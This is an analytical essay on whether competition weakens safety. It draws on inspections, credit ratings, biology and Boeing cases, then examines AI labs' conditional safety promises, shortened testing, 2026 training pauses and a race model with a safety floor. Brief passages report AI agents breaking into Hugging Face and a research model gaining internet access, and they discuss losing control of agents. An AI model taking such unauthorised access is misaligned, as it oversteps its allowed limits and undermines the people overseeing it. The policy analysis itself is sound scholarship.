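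The same law bound every garage, so the shared baseline had full coverage. The state also enforced it with penalties, making nearly 7,000 audits and suspending or revoking 175 licences in 2010. The weak point was verification, and competition did no measurable damage where the test was harder to fake.

New stations responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established stations did. The new stations had few regular customers, and 40% of them closed within a year. But a new station with no rival nearby was a little stricter than an established one.

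Nobody retested the cars, so Bennett and colleagues had to infer cheating from patterns in the results. They also accept that they can't prove competition caused the cheating, because garages choose where to open. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that fits the results for fleet stations and older cars as well.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found carmakers cheated on emissions more often where competition was fiercer. The research measured competition by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead. It avoided laboratory results because Volkswagen had fitted devices that detected when a car was probably being tested and changed how it ran.

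### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay them. Investors use the rating for free. The company wants a high rating, which lets it borrow more cheaply, while investors want an accurate one.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated bond ratings until Fitch expanded. Fitch's share in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study how the two older agencies reacted.

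Their ratings went up. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one company in five got a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the figure dropped to one in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds it was one in 17.

The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. The exact ratios deserve some caution because only about 1% of the ratings in the data, fewer than 200, preceded a default.

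Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is reputation. An agency gives up a client's goodwill today to protect its reputation for accuracy, which will bring in business later. If rivals are going to take much of that business anyway, the reputation is worth less. Mistakes also take a long time to show, since agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they fall due.

Researchers disagree about whether Fitch's growth inflated ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to account for such hidden differences between industries and found no sign of inflated ratings. The evidence on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that the two big agencies gave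 higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

The evidence from credit ratings is therefore much weaker than the evidence from car inspections. The ratings studies also cover only corporate and government bonds, so they provide little evidence about the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

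### Scientists afraid of being beaten

Scientists race for credit, which goes mostly to whoever publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by firing X-rays at crystals. This field suits the question unusually well because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores each structure on how precisely it was determined and how well it fits the experimental data. Researchers can therefore measure the quality of a team's work separately from the importance of the protein.

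Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite 20,434 protein structures, each the first published for its protein, using only what was known beforehand. Teams were about 60% more likely to race for proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations than for those at the 10th. Biologists finished the structures of the 90th-percentile proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

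Promising proteins could simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size made little difference to the result, but other things can also make a protein difficult, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups as well. These groups aim to fill gaps in the archive and write papers about only a fifth of their structures. Their quality also fell as a protein's promise rose, but less steeply. The difference between the two slopes, 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. It may be too low if the public groups also compete a little.

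They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with some early results. The biologists expected to finish in 11 months if they were told that a rival was almost certainly doing the same work, and in 17 months if they were told that almost certainly no one else was. Yet those with a rival scored only 3.4% lower on a list of precautions they planned to take. People may not like to admit in a survey that they would cut corners, so the real effect could be larger. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, most fields showed the same pattern.

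Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. A moderate difference in reward between finishing first and second was evidently enough to make people hurry.

Other scientists pay much of the cost. By a common rule of thumb, more than a third of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too blurred for designing drugs. Later teams closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start again. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. But everyone got a first version some months earlier, which is good enough for many purposes.

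### Whether competition makes people care less

The mechanics and biologists in these studies may have cared about others as much as anyone, but cut corners because they would otherwise have lost customers or credit. Or competition itself may make people more callous. Laboratory experiments can help distinguish between these explanations.

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a market in Switzerland in which sellers could offer either a cheap product that took money from a bystander or a harmless one that cost more to make. Many sellers offered the harmless product, and many buyers paid extra for it. This persisted across rounds, and adding more sellers generally didn't change it.

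The result of a single experiment, however, may depend on details of the game. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had independent teams design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of these designs with about 18,000 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if the effect were a full tenth, a random person from a non-competitive group would behave more morally than a random person from a competitive group only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference.

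Results also varied across the designs by much more than chance would explain, so Huber and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from any one of them. That caution applies to both the encouraging result from Switzerland and the online AI race with 172 pairs.

These findings rule out the sweeping claim that competition corrupts people, but they fit the field studies quite well. In New York, nearby rivals made garages more lenient where drivers rewarded leniency, but had no significant effect for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Laboratory markets also end too soon for careless firms to outgrow careful ones.

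### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. Boeing was still considering a completely new aeroplane to compete with it when American Airlines, one of Boeing's most important customers, ordered 260 Airbus jets in July 2011. Boeing's board approved new engines for its existing 737 the following month.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down, but the software relied on a single sensor at a time. In Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

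The transport committee of the U.S. House of Representatives published its findings on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. Its Democratic majority listed pressure to compete with the A320neo first among five themes. It described efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule, most clearly in pilot training. Airlines dislike paying for simulator training, so Boeing made avoiding it a goal of the programme. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training. Boeing employees noted in 2013 that presenting the MCAS software as a new function might mean more work on certification and training. The pilots of the first plane that crashed had not been told that the software existed.

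Like New York's drivers, the airlines were customers asking for less of a precaution. But the airlines didn't know what they were giving up, and they would certainly not have chosen the crashes.

Many other things went wrong. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react within seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and key FAA officials didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development. The House committee also accused Boeing of withholding information. Indonesia's investigators found nine factors behind the first crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records at the airline. A panel appointed by the U.S. transport secretary was less critical of the FAA and concluded that certifying the MAX as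 an all-new plane would not have made it safer.

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing was in a hurry and cared so much about training costs. It doesn't explain the single sensor, which a company with more time might also have chosen. The haste also badly hurt Boeing itself. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, which cost the company more than $20 billion. A race can lead a company to take risks that are bad even for its own shareholders, if the benefits arrive in the next sales campaign and the accident is years away and may never happen.

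### Why flying got safer anyway

The airlines that fly these planes compete hard. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling their fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Fares fell, adjusted for inflation, and many airlines went bankrupt. Flying did not become more dangerous, which suggests that competition doesn't always lower safety.

Air travel became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and a collision over Washington in January 2025, no accident on a U.S. passenger airline killed more than one passenger.

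Better engines, radar and simulators account for much of the improvement, and they might have come without deregulation. So we can't conclude that competition made flying safer, only that fierce competition on price is compatible with large gains in safety.

One reason is that every American airline has to meet the same minimum standards for maintenance, pilot training and rest, so none can undercut the others by skimping on them. Another is that an airline with a reputation for crashing loses its customers. Passengers can't inspect an engine, but a crash is front-page news, investigators publish its causes, and most of the people it kills are passengers and crew.

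Financial trouble can still lead companies to lower their standards within the rules. In 1990, the economist Nancy Rose found that lower profits at American airlines, particularly smaller ones, tended to be followed by more accidents. Strict common rules can also fail when the company being checked does much of the checking, as happened with the MAX.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ in whether the people choosing a supplier can see the quality, and in whether they suffer when it is poor.

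| Case | Can the chooser see poor quality? | Does the chooser suffer from it? | With more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car inspections | Yes, drivers know they want a pass | Hardly | More false passes |
| Corporate credit ratings | Partly, and only after years | No, investors do | Probably less accurate, but disputed |
| Protein structures | Yes, the archive scores them | A little, later users suffer more | Lower quality |
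| Share recommendations | Yes, within months | Yes | Better |
| Airline safety | Only after accidents | Yes | Safer, under common rules |

Becker and Milbourn draw on other people's research for a contrast with stock analysts, who recommend shares. The investment funds that use an analyst's advice also pay for it, indirectly, and soon find out whether it was any good.

Seeing quality helps only if the person who sees it also wants it. Anyone can look up how blurred a protein structure is, but most of the credit still goes to the first team. In car inspections, seeing quality makes matters worse, because drivers use what they know to find the most lenient garage. A buyer who wants quality but can't see it has the same problem as Akerlof's used-car buyers, and competition may then reward whoever spends least on quality.

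Insurance ratings don't fit the pattern. Becker and Milbourn report that they became more informative when Standard & Poor's began rating insurers, which only one agency had rated before, even though insurers have the same reasons as bond issuers to want flattering ratings. A first rival may improve ratings even if a third makes them worse, since even a poor second opinion can expose a monopolist's careless work. Becker and Milbourn suspect that concern for reputation works best with some competition but not too much.

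Who pays can also change. Rating agencies once charged investors, who wanted accuracy. The agencies switched to charging the companies they rated in the early 1970s, around the time that cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share reports without paying. Most of the agencies' income then came from customers who preferred a high rating to a correct one. An AI model's buyer is in the investor's position when the model gives wrong answers, but closer to the driver's when it helps a criminal attack a stranger.

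## What AI companies have done under competition

AI companies mostly write their own safety rules. A developer's published safety framework describes which tests and safeguards its models need, and anyone can compare versions to see whether the rules have loosened. If competition caused the loosening, we would expect companies to drop their most expensive promises first, and to do so when rivals are close. But companies also change their rules after accidents, under government pressure, or because they understand the risks better.

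### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) restates the promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

The original 2023 promise allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader exception in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the U.S. government to regulate.

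Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic's own plan is to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects and publish reports on the risks. Its recommendation for the industry is much harder to meet. Each developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including hackers backed by powerful states and the company's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

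Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the promise before any rival had tested it.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It keeps both the division and the reason for it.

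### Which promises depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic crosses that threshold, roughly, when AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress is twice as fast as normal and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

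| Situation once such a model exists or is imminent | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with one, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |
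| Rivals are close and their precautions are unclear | No promise to delay |

The last two rows don't appear in the appendix. They cover the cases where neither of the appendix's conditions holds, and the third row describes the situation in which a race to the bottom would happen.

Anthropic needs "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor before it has to match their precautions. Suppose five rivals are close, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of obtaining such evidence about each of them, independently. The chance of obtaining it about all five is only 33%. Companies guard their secrets, so Anthropic will often lack the evidence, and these terms then leave it free to continue.

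Third, if a competitor adopts a single safeguard that is much better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Making a promise conditional doesn't always weaken it. If Anthropic will be careful only when its rivals are, they have a reason to take precautions and let others check them, which they wouldn't have if Anthropic were careful regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm's decision to stop is worth much more if its rival will see it and stop too. For Anthropic's promise to have this effect, rivals would need to make similar promises and be able to tell whether Anthropic had kept its own.

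Anthropic may also pause when the appendix doesn't require it. It added a sentence saying so in April, which it called a clarification, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. If it goes ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with competitors and an account of its efforts to get the risk regulated. When that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must both explicitly approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competition as an excuse, but everyone who enforces them is part of its own governance.

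### How much of the rewrite competition explains

In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave as a reason that it wanted more transparency and accountability in its decisions. The policy now requires a risk report every three to six months, and an outside review when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

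Measuring models' capabilities had also become a problem. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic published a note saying that its newest model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company liked.

That note fits two explanations. A company has good reason to redefine a threshold it finds it can't measure, but also to remove the burdensome duties attached to a threshold it is about to reach. Anthropic's choice of which promises to keep suggests that the burden mattered. It still promises safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as its current ones, which engineering has made much cheaper, but it no longer promises unilaterally to meet the standard that might have stopped it for months.

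Competition can explain why the duty to wait now depends on rivals, and Anthropic itself gives this explanation. Measurement problems can't explain it. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that competition can weaken what a company promises, but it leaves open whether competition has weakened what Anthropic does.

Critics dispute the claim that a developer would lose its influence if it stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that by chief executive Dario Amodei's own account, a company in second place can improve its rivals' practices. Amodei says a company has less influence from that position, but a slower race may be worth the loss.

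Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project suggests that a pause could achieve something even before others agree to one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal, and resuming only if negotiations fail. Lifland is discussing national policy, and a single company has much less to offer in such a negotiation, but its pause can also change what rivals expect.

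### The threshold arrives

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic applied the new rules and told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the two earlier versions of the prospectus. In October, Anthropic had said that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. In November it removed that line and based its decision on what it expects from future models. It stated in a separate document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

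The decision followed a disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that the reviewers calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private report, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it.

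A week before the date METR examined, Anthropic had narrowed the definition. Under version 3.4, the company hasn't met the threshold if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down equally, leaving overall progress steady. A company trying to avoid its own rules might make such a change. But Anthropic also had real difficulty defining the start of runaway improvement, as it acknowledged, and four months later it declared the threshold met based on a forecast. A company determined to escape the rule would be unlikely to do that unless meeting the threshold had only light consequences.

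They may be. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no rival will soon have such a model. It would also struggle to get strong evidence that every close rival has contained the risk. If neither condition holds, the appendix doesn't require a delay. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

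In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

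That last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the least careful company sets the limit. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's score is 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 30. The condition would let OpenAI go down to 31. If every company had the same clause, they could all end up just above 30.

The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, and how well it works depends on the danger. Someone who wants help making a weapon will look for the least protected model, so once one company offers that help freely, a second careless company adds less risk. With accidents inside a company, one developer's carelessness doesn't make another's any less dangerous. If two developers each run an independent 2% risk of losing control of their agents, the chance that at least one will is almost 4%. Such a clause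 is therefore much easier to defend for safeguards against misuse than for the containment of a company's own AI.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it described new requirements, including evidence-based arguments that a model is safe and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. The new rules may not keep the 2025 clause.

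In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions do society little good unless all relevant developers take them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. These terms are broader and vaguer than OpenAI's clause, and they don't include a list of conditions like OpenAI's.

No public evidence shows that any of the three companies has used these terms to remove a safeguard. They may not have needed to. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell, because only some of the clauses require an announcement. A company can also skip a precaution it never promised without invoking any clause.

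### Less time for testing

Haste should show most clearly in testing, because every day of testing can delay a release. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. It announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. Competition for attention is the most natural explanation for that date, which OpenAI didn't need to choose in order to understand the risk better.

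In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some OpenAI testers had days to do work that once took months. This may reflect haste, but it may also reflect efficiency, since automated tests are faster and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less new work. To tell which, we would need to know how many faults the shorter tests missed, and companies don't publish that.

Anthropic's decision to test its models less often shows how ambiguous such changes can be. Its 2023 policy required thorough testing at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Such omissions can make a dangerous model look harmless,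 so better tests may well have been worth more than frequent ones. But Anthropic could also have hired more testers and kept the old interval, and it chose the cheaper option, as a company under competitive pressure would.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. In the December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got a D or D−. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each risen slightly since July. No company scored above a D for its preparations to keep AI from threatening humanity's existence.

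In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, weaker teams cut safety more than stronger ones when each team knows only its own capability. The low grades of the companies further behind fit that prediction. They also fit simpler explanations, such as smaller safety budgets and a panel that relies heavily on what companies publish. The small rises in grades count against a general collapse in standards up to the end of 2025, but they predate Anthropic's rewrite and the incidents of 2026.

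### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two AI companies in a race to the bottom stopped by themselves, though companies in such a race would be unlikely to do so, especially when level with their rivals.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By the time it resumed, it had set up a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. It also kept live internet access out of its frontier training when it resumed.

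Incidents are the obvious explanation for the pauses. The first came about a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and another break-in could have harmed the company far more than losing eleven days of training. Political pressure was also strong. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach in September, and AI companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House on 29 September, during the second pause. The pauses therefore show that competition didn't prevent a leading company from stopping when the danger to itself was large enough, but not that OpenAI would stop to protect strangers if nobody were watching. The delay did little visible damage, since OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic again by the middle of November.

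*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an American rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up nearly half the lead.

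Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This wait slows progress less than it seems to, because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that such 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by about 37 days.

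A simple competition model doesn't predict any of this, though some of it could fit the model if Anthropic had other things to gain. The company announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when it no longer had to impress buyers of new shares but still had investors to satisfy. Amodei used the same essay to propose legislation, and a company that already follows a rule loses less when the rule becomes law. Outsiders also can't check when training would otherwise have started. But the delay appears to have gone beyond what the appendix on competitors clearly required, so in this case Anthropic was more careful than it had promised to be.

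Anthropic has also let outsiders see more. In September, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside it with access like an employee's, and they had begun work by late November. Anthropic made this promise before the companies signed the White House commitments, which recommend similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei presented it as the first step in pacing AI, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, within days, leaders of some of the other large companies backed his call. A company gives up little by supporting a slowdown for everyone, so this support is weaker evidence than a pause would be.

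### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

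The two-firm example from the start shows how strong such an effect must be to change the firms' choices. Suppose that when one firm is careful and the other hasty, recruits and customers worth *r* move from the hasty firm to the careful one. The hasty firm then gets 75 − *r* and the careful one 20 + *r*. If its rival is careful, a firm does better by being careful too when 50 > 75 − *r*. If its rival is hasty, it does better by being careful when 20 + *r* > 45. Both conditions require *r* to be more than 25. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and the race to the bottom becomes a race to the top. If *r* is less than 25, both firms still hurry.

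Most practices cost much less than 25, though, and companies can adopt them one at a time. If publishing a risk report costs a company 1 and attracts recruits worth 2, rivals will soon publish reports as well. A six-month delay might attract the same recruits but cost 15. We should therefore expect the race to the top to spread cheap, visible practices much more than costly precautions or ones that outsiders can't check.

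The history of safety frameworks fits Amodei's mechanism quite well. OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic published its first, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were asking for such documents at the same time, which could explain much of the spread. Amodei's account of the recruits is the best evidence for his mechanism, but he also has the most reason to believe in it. His account would be more convincing if rival companies described the same pressure.

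Mowshowitz likes the idea but thinks it could mislead Anthropic's rivals. Job candidates at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may exaggerate how much a safety practice matters to them, and rivals may then overestimate how much the practice helps with recruiting. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. His larger objection is that Anthropic also has to compete at building powerful AI, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more mixed verdict, that the company has made real sacrifices to take bold stands but at other times has been deeply disappointing.

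Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the copied precautions reduce the danger and how much the extra speed adds to it. If every company's precautions cut the risk of a catastrophe by a fifth, but the faster race raises it by a third, the risk ends up about 7% higher. Nobody has measured either number. Amodei thinks careful engineering can make the risks very small. If he is right, better practices justify a good deal of extra speed. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices fall far short.

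Companies can also copy each other's loopholes. Anthropic added its footnote about careless rivals in October 2024. Google DeepMind's framework had a condition about other developers by February 2025, and OpenAI's had one by April. They may have reached the idea independently, since it would occur to any company with competitors.

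## How a shared baseline changes the incentives

Clauses like these let a company relax its precautions when a rival is careless. A shared baseline takes away that excuse by requiring the rival to be careful too. We can estimate the effect with Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 race model, in which teams give up safety to gain speed. Their model has no minimum standard, so we add one in the calculations below, which are an illustration and not their results.

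### Two teams and a minimum of 0.9

In one version of the model, nobody knows how capable any team is. If two teams compete (*n* = 2), capabilities range from 0 to 1 (*µ* = 1), and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*) = 0.5, and the disaster risk is 50%. Each team wins half the time and half of its wins avoid disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25.

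Now suppose a rule forbids any safety level below 0.9. Both teams would still like to go lower, so both choose exactly 0.9, and the risk falls to 10%. Each team still wins half the time, because both have given up the same amount of speed. Each team's expected payoff rises to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The rule does not make the teams worse off in this model because precautions only affect who wins. Real precautions also take money and delay useful products, so real companies would gain less from the rule than the teams do.

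If the rule applies to only one team, the other can choose any safety level *s*. Its chance of winning is 1 − (*s* + 0.1)²/2, and its expected payoff is that chance multiplied by *s*. The payoff is highest when *s* is about 0.75.

| Teams the rule binds | Disaster risk | Payoff to a bound team | Payoff to a free team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | – | 0.25 |
| One | 20% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Both | 10% | 0.45 | – |

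Binding only one team reduces risk about three quarters as much as binding both, partly because the free team also becomes more careful, raising its safety from 0.5 to 0.75. The free team now wins 64% of the time, so it has less need to cut corners and more to lose from a disaster.

The bound team also does better than it did in the unregulated race, with 0.33 instead of 0.25. A team would therefore want to make a binding promise to be careful if it could, even if its rival promised nothing. But once the rival has settled on 0.75, the team that promised could secretly drop to about 0.65 and get 0.39. A rival that expects this has no reason to relax. The promise helps the team only if the team can't easily take it back, and a company can usually rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments.

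A team does best when it stays free and the other is bound, which gives it a payoff of 0.48. Each team would rather accept the rule than have no rule, but would prefer the other to accept it alone. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, and it can leave each side waiting for the other to go first.

### Free riders among five teams

Self-restraint looks less attractive when more teams are racing. With five teams and *µ* = 2, the unregulated race has a 60% risk of disaster. The next table shows how the outcome changes as the safety minimum of 0.9 binds more teams. The teams it doesn't bind keep cutting safety until their safety level is about twice their chance of winning, when further cuts no longer benefit them.

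| Teams bound | Disaster risk | Payoff to each bound team | Payoff to each free team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | 0.080 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.054 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.085 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 28% | 0.120 | 0.181 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.152 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.180 | – |

A team that binds itself alone now ends up worse off. If it wins, its chance of success rises from 40% to 90%, but its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 6%. If two teams both bind themselves, they come out slightly ahead. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used *k* for the size of the smallest group that gains from restraint even though everyone else carries on as before, so *k* is 2 here.

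Free riders, who benefit from others' restraint without showing any themselves, gain more than the members at every stage. Any team that joins gives something up, as the fifth does when it drops from 0.211 to 0.180. So no team would join by itself, although all five would do much better if everyone were bound than with no rule. Schelling treats this as the many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma.

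A rule that covers four teams out of five cuts the risk from 60% to 18%, so it would be a mistake to wait for everyone. But the four need some reason not to leave. The figures in the table also depend on all the teams being equally promising and on researchers and investors not moving to the team the rule doesn't cover. If that team were the strongest, or became the strongest because the others were bound, the rule would reduce the risk by much less.

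### Hockey helmets

Schelling begins his paper with the 1969 injury of Teddy Green, a Boston Bruins player hit in the head by a hockey stick. Afterward, *Newsweek* asked why players didn't wear helmets. One star blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule. One said it was foolish to play without a helmet, but he did so because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that people who watched the Bruins on television knew he hadn't.

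According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players never wear helmets when they are free to choose, but almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. If so, their behaviour on the ice is a poor guide to the rule they want. Likewise, an AI company that races while asking for regulation may actually want it, although a company can also ask for rules it doesn't expect to get.

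A rule can also change how a precaution looks to others. Schelling points out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look like a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet the league requires. Similarly, an AI company that delays a model by itself may look to investors as if it has fallen behind, but a delay required of every company doesn't give that impression.

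The comparison fails when the people at risk aren't the ones voting. A helmet protects the player who wears it, so players have good reason to vote for the rule. But much of the harm that an AI company's precautions prevent would fall on strangers, who would have no vote if only the companies chose the rule.

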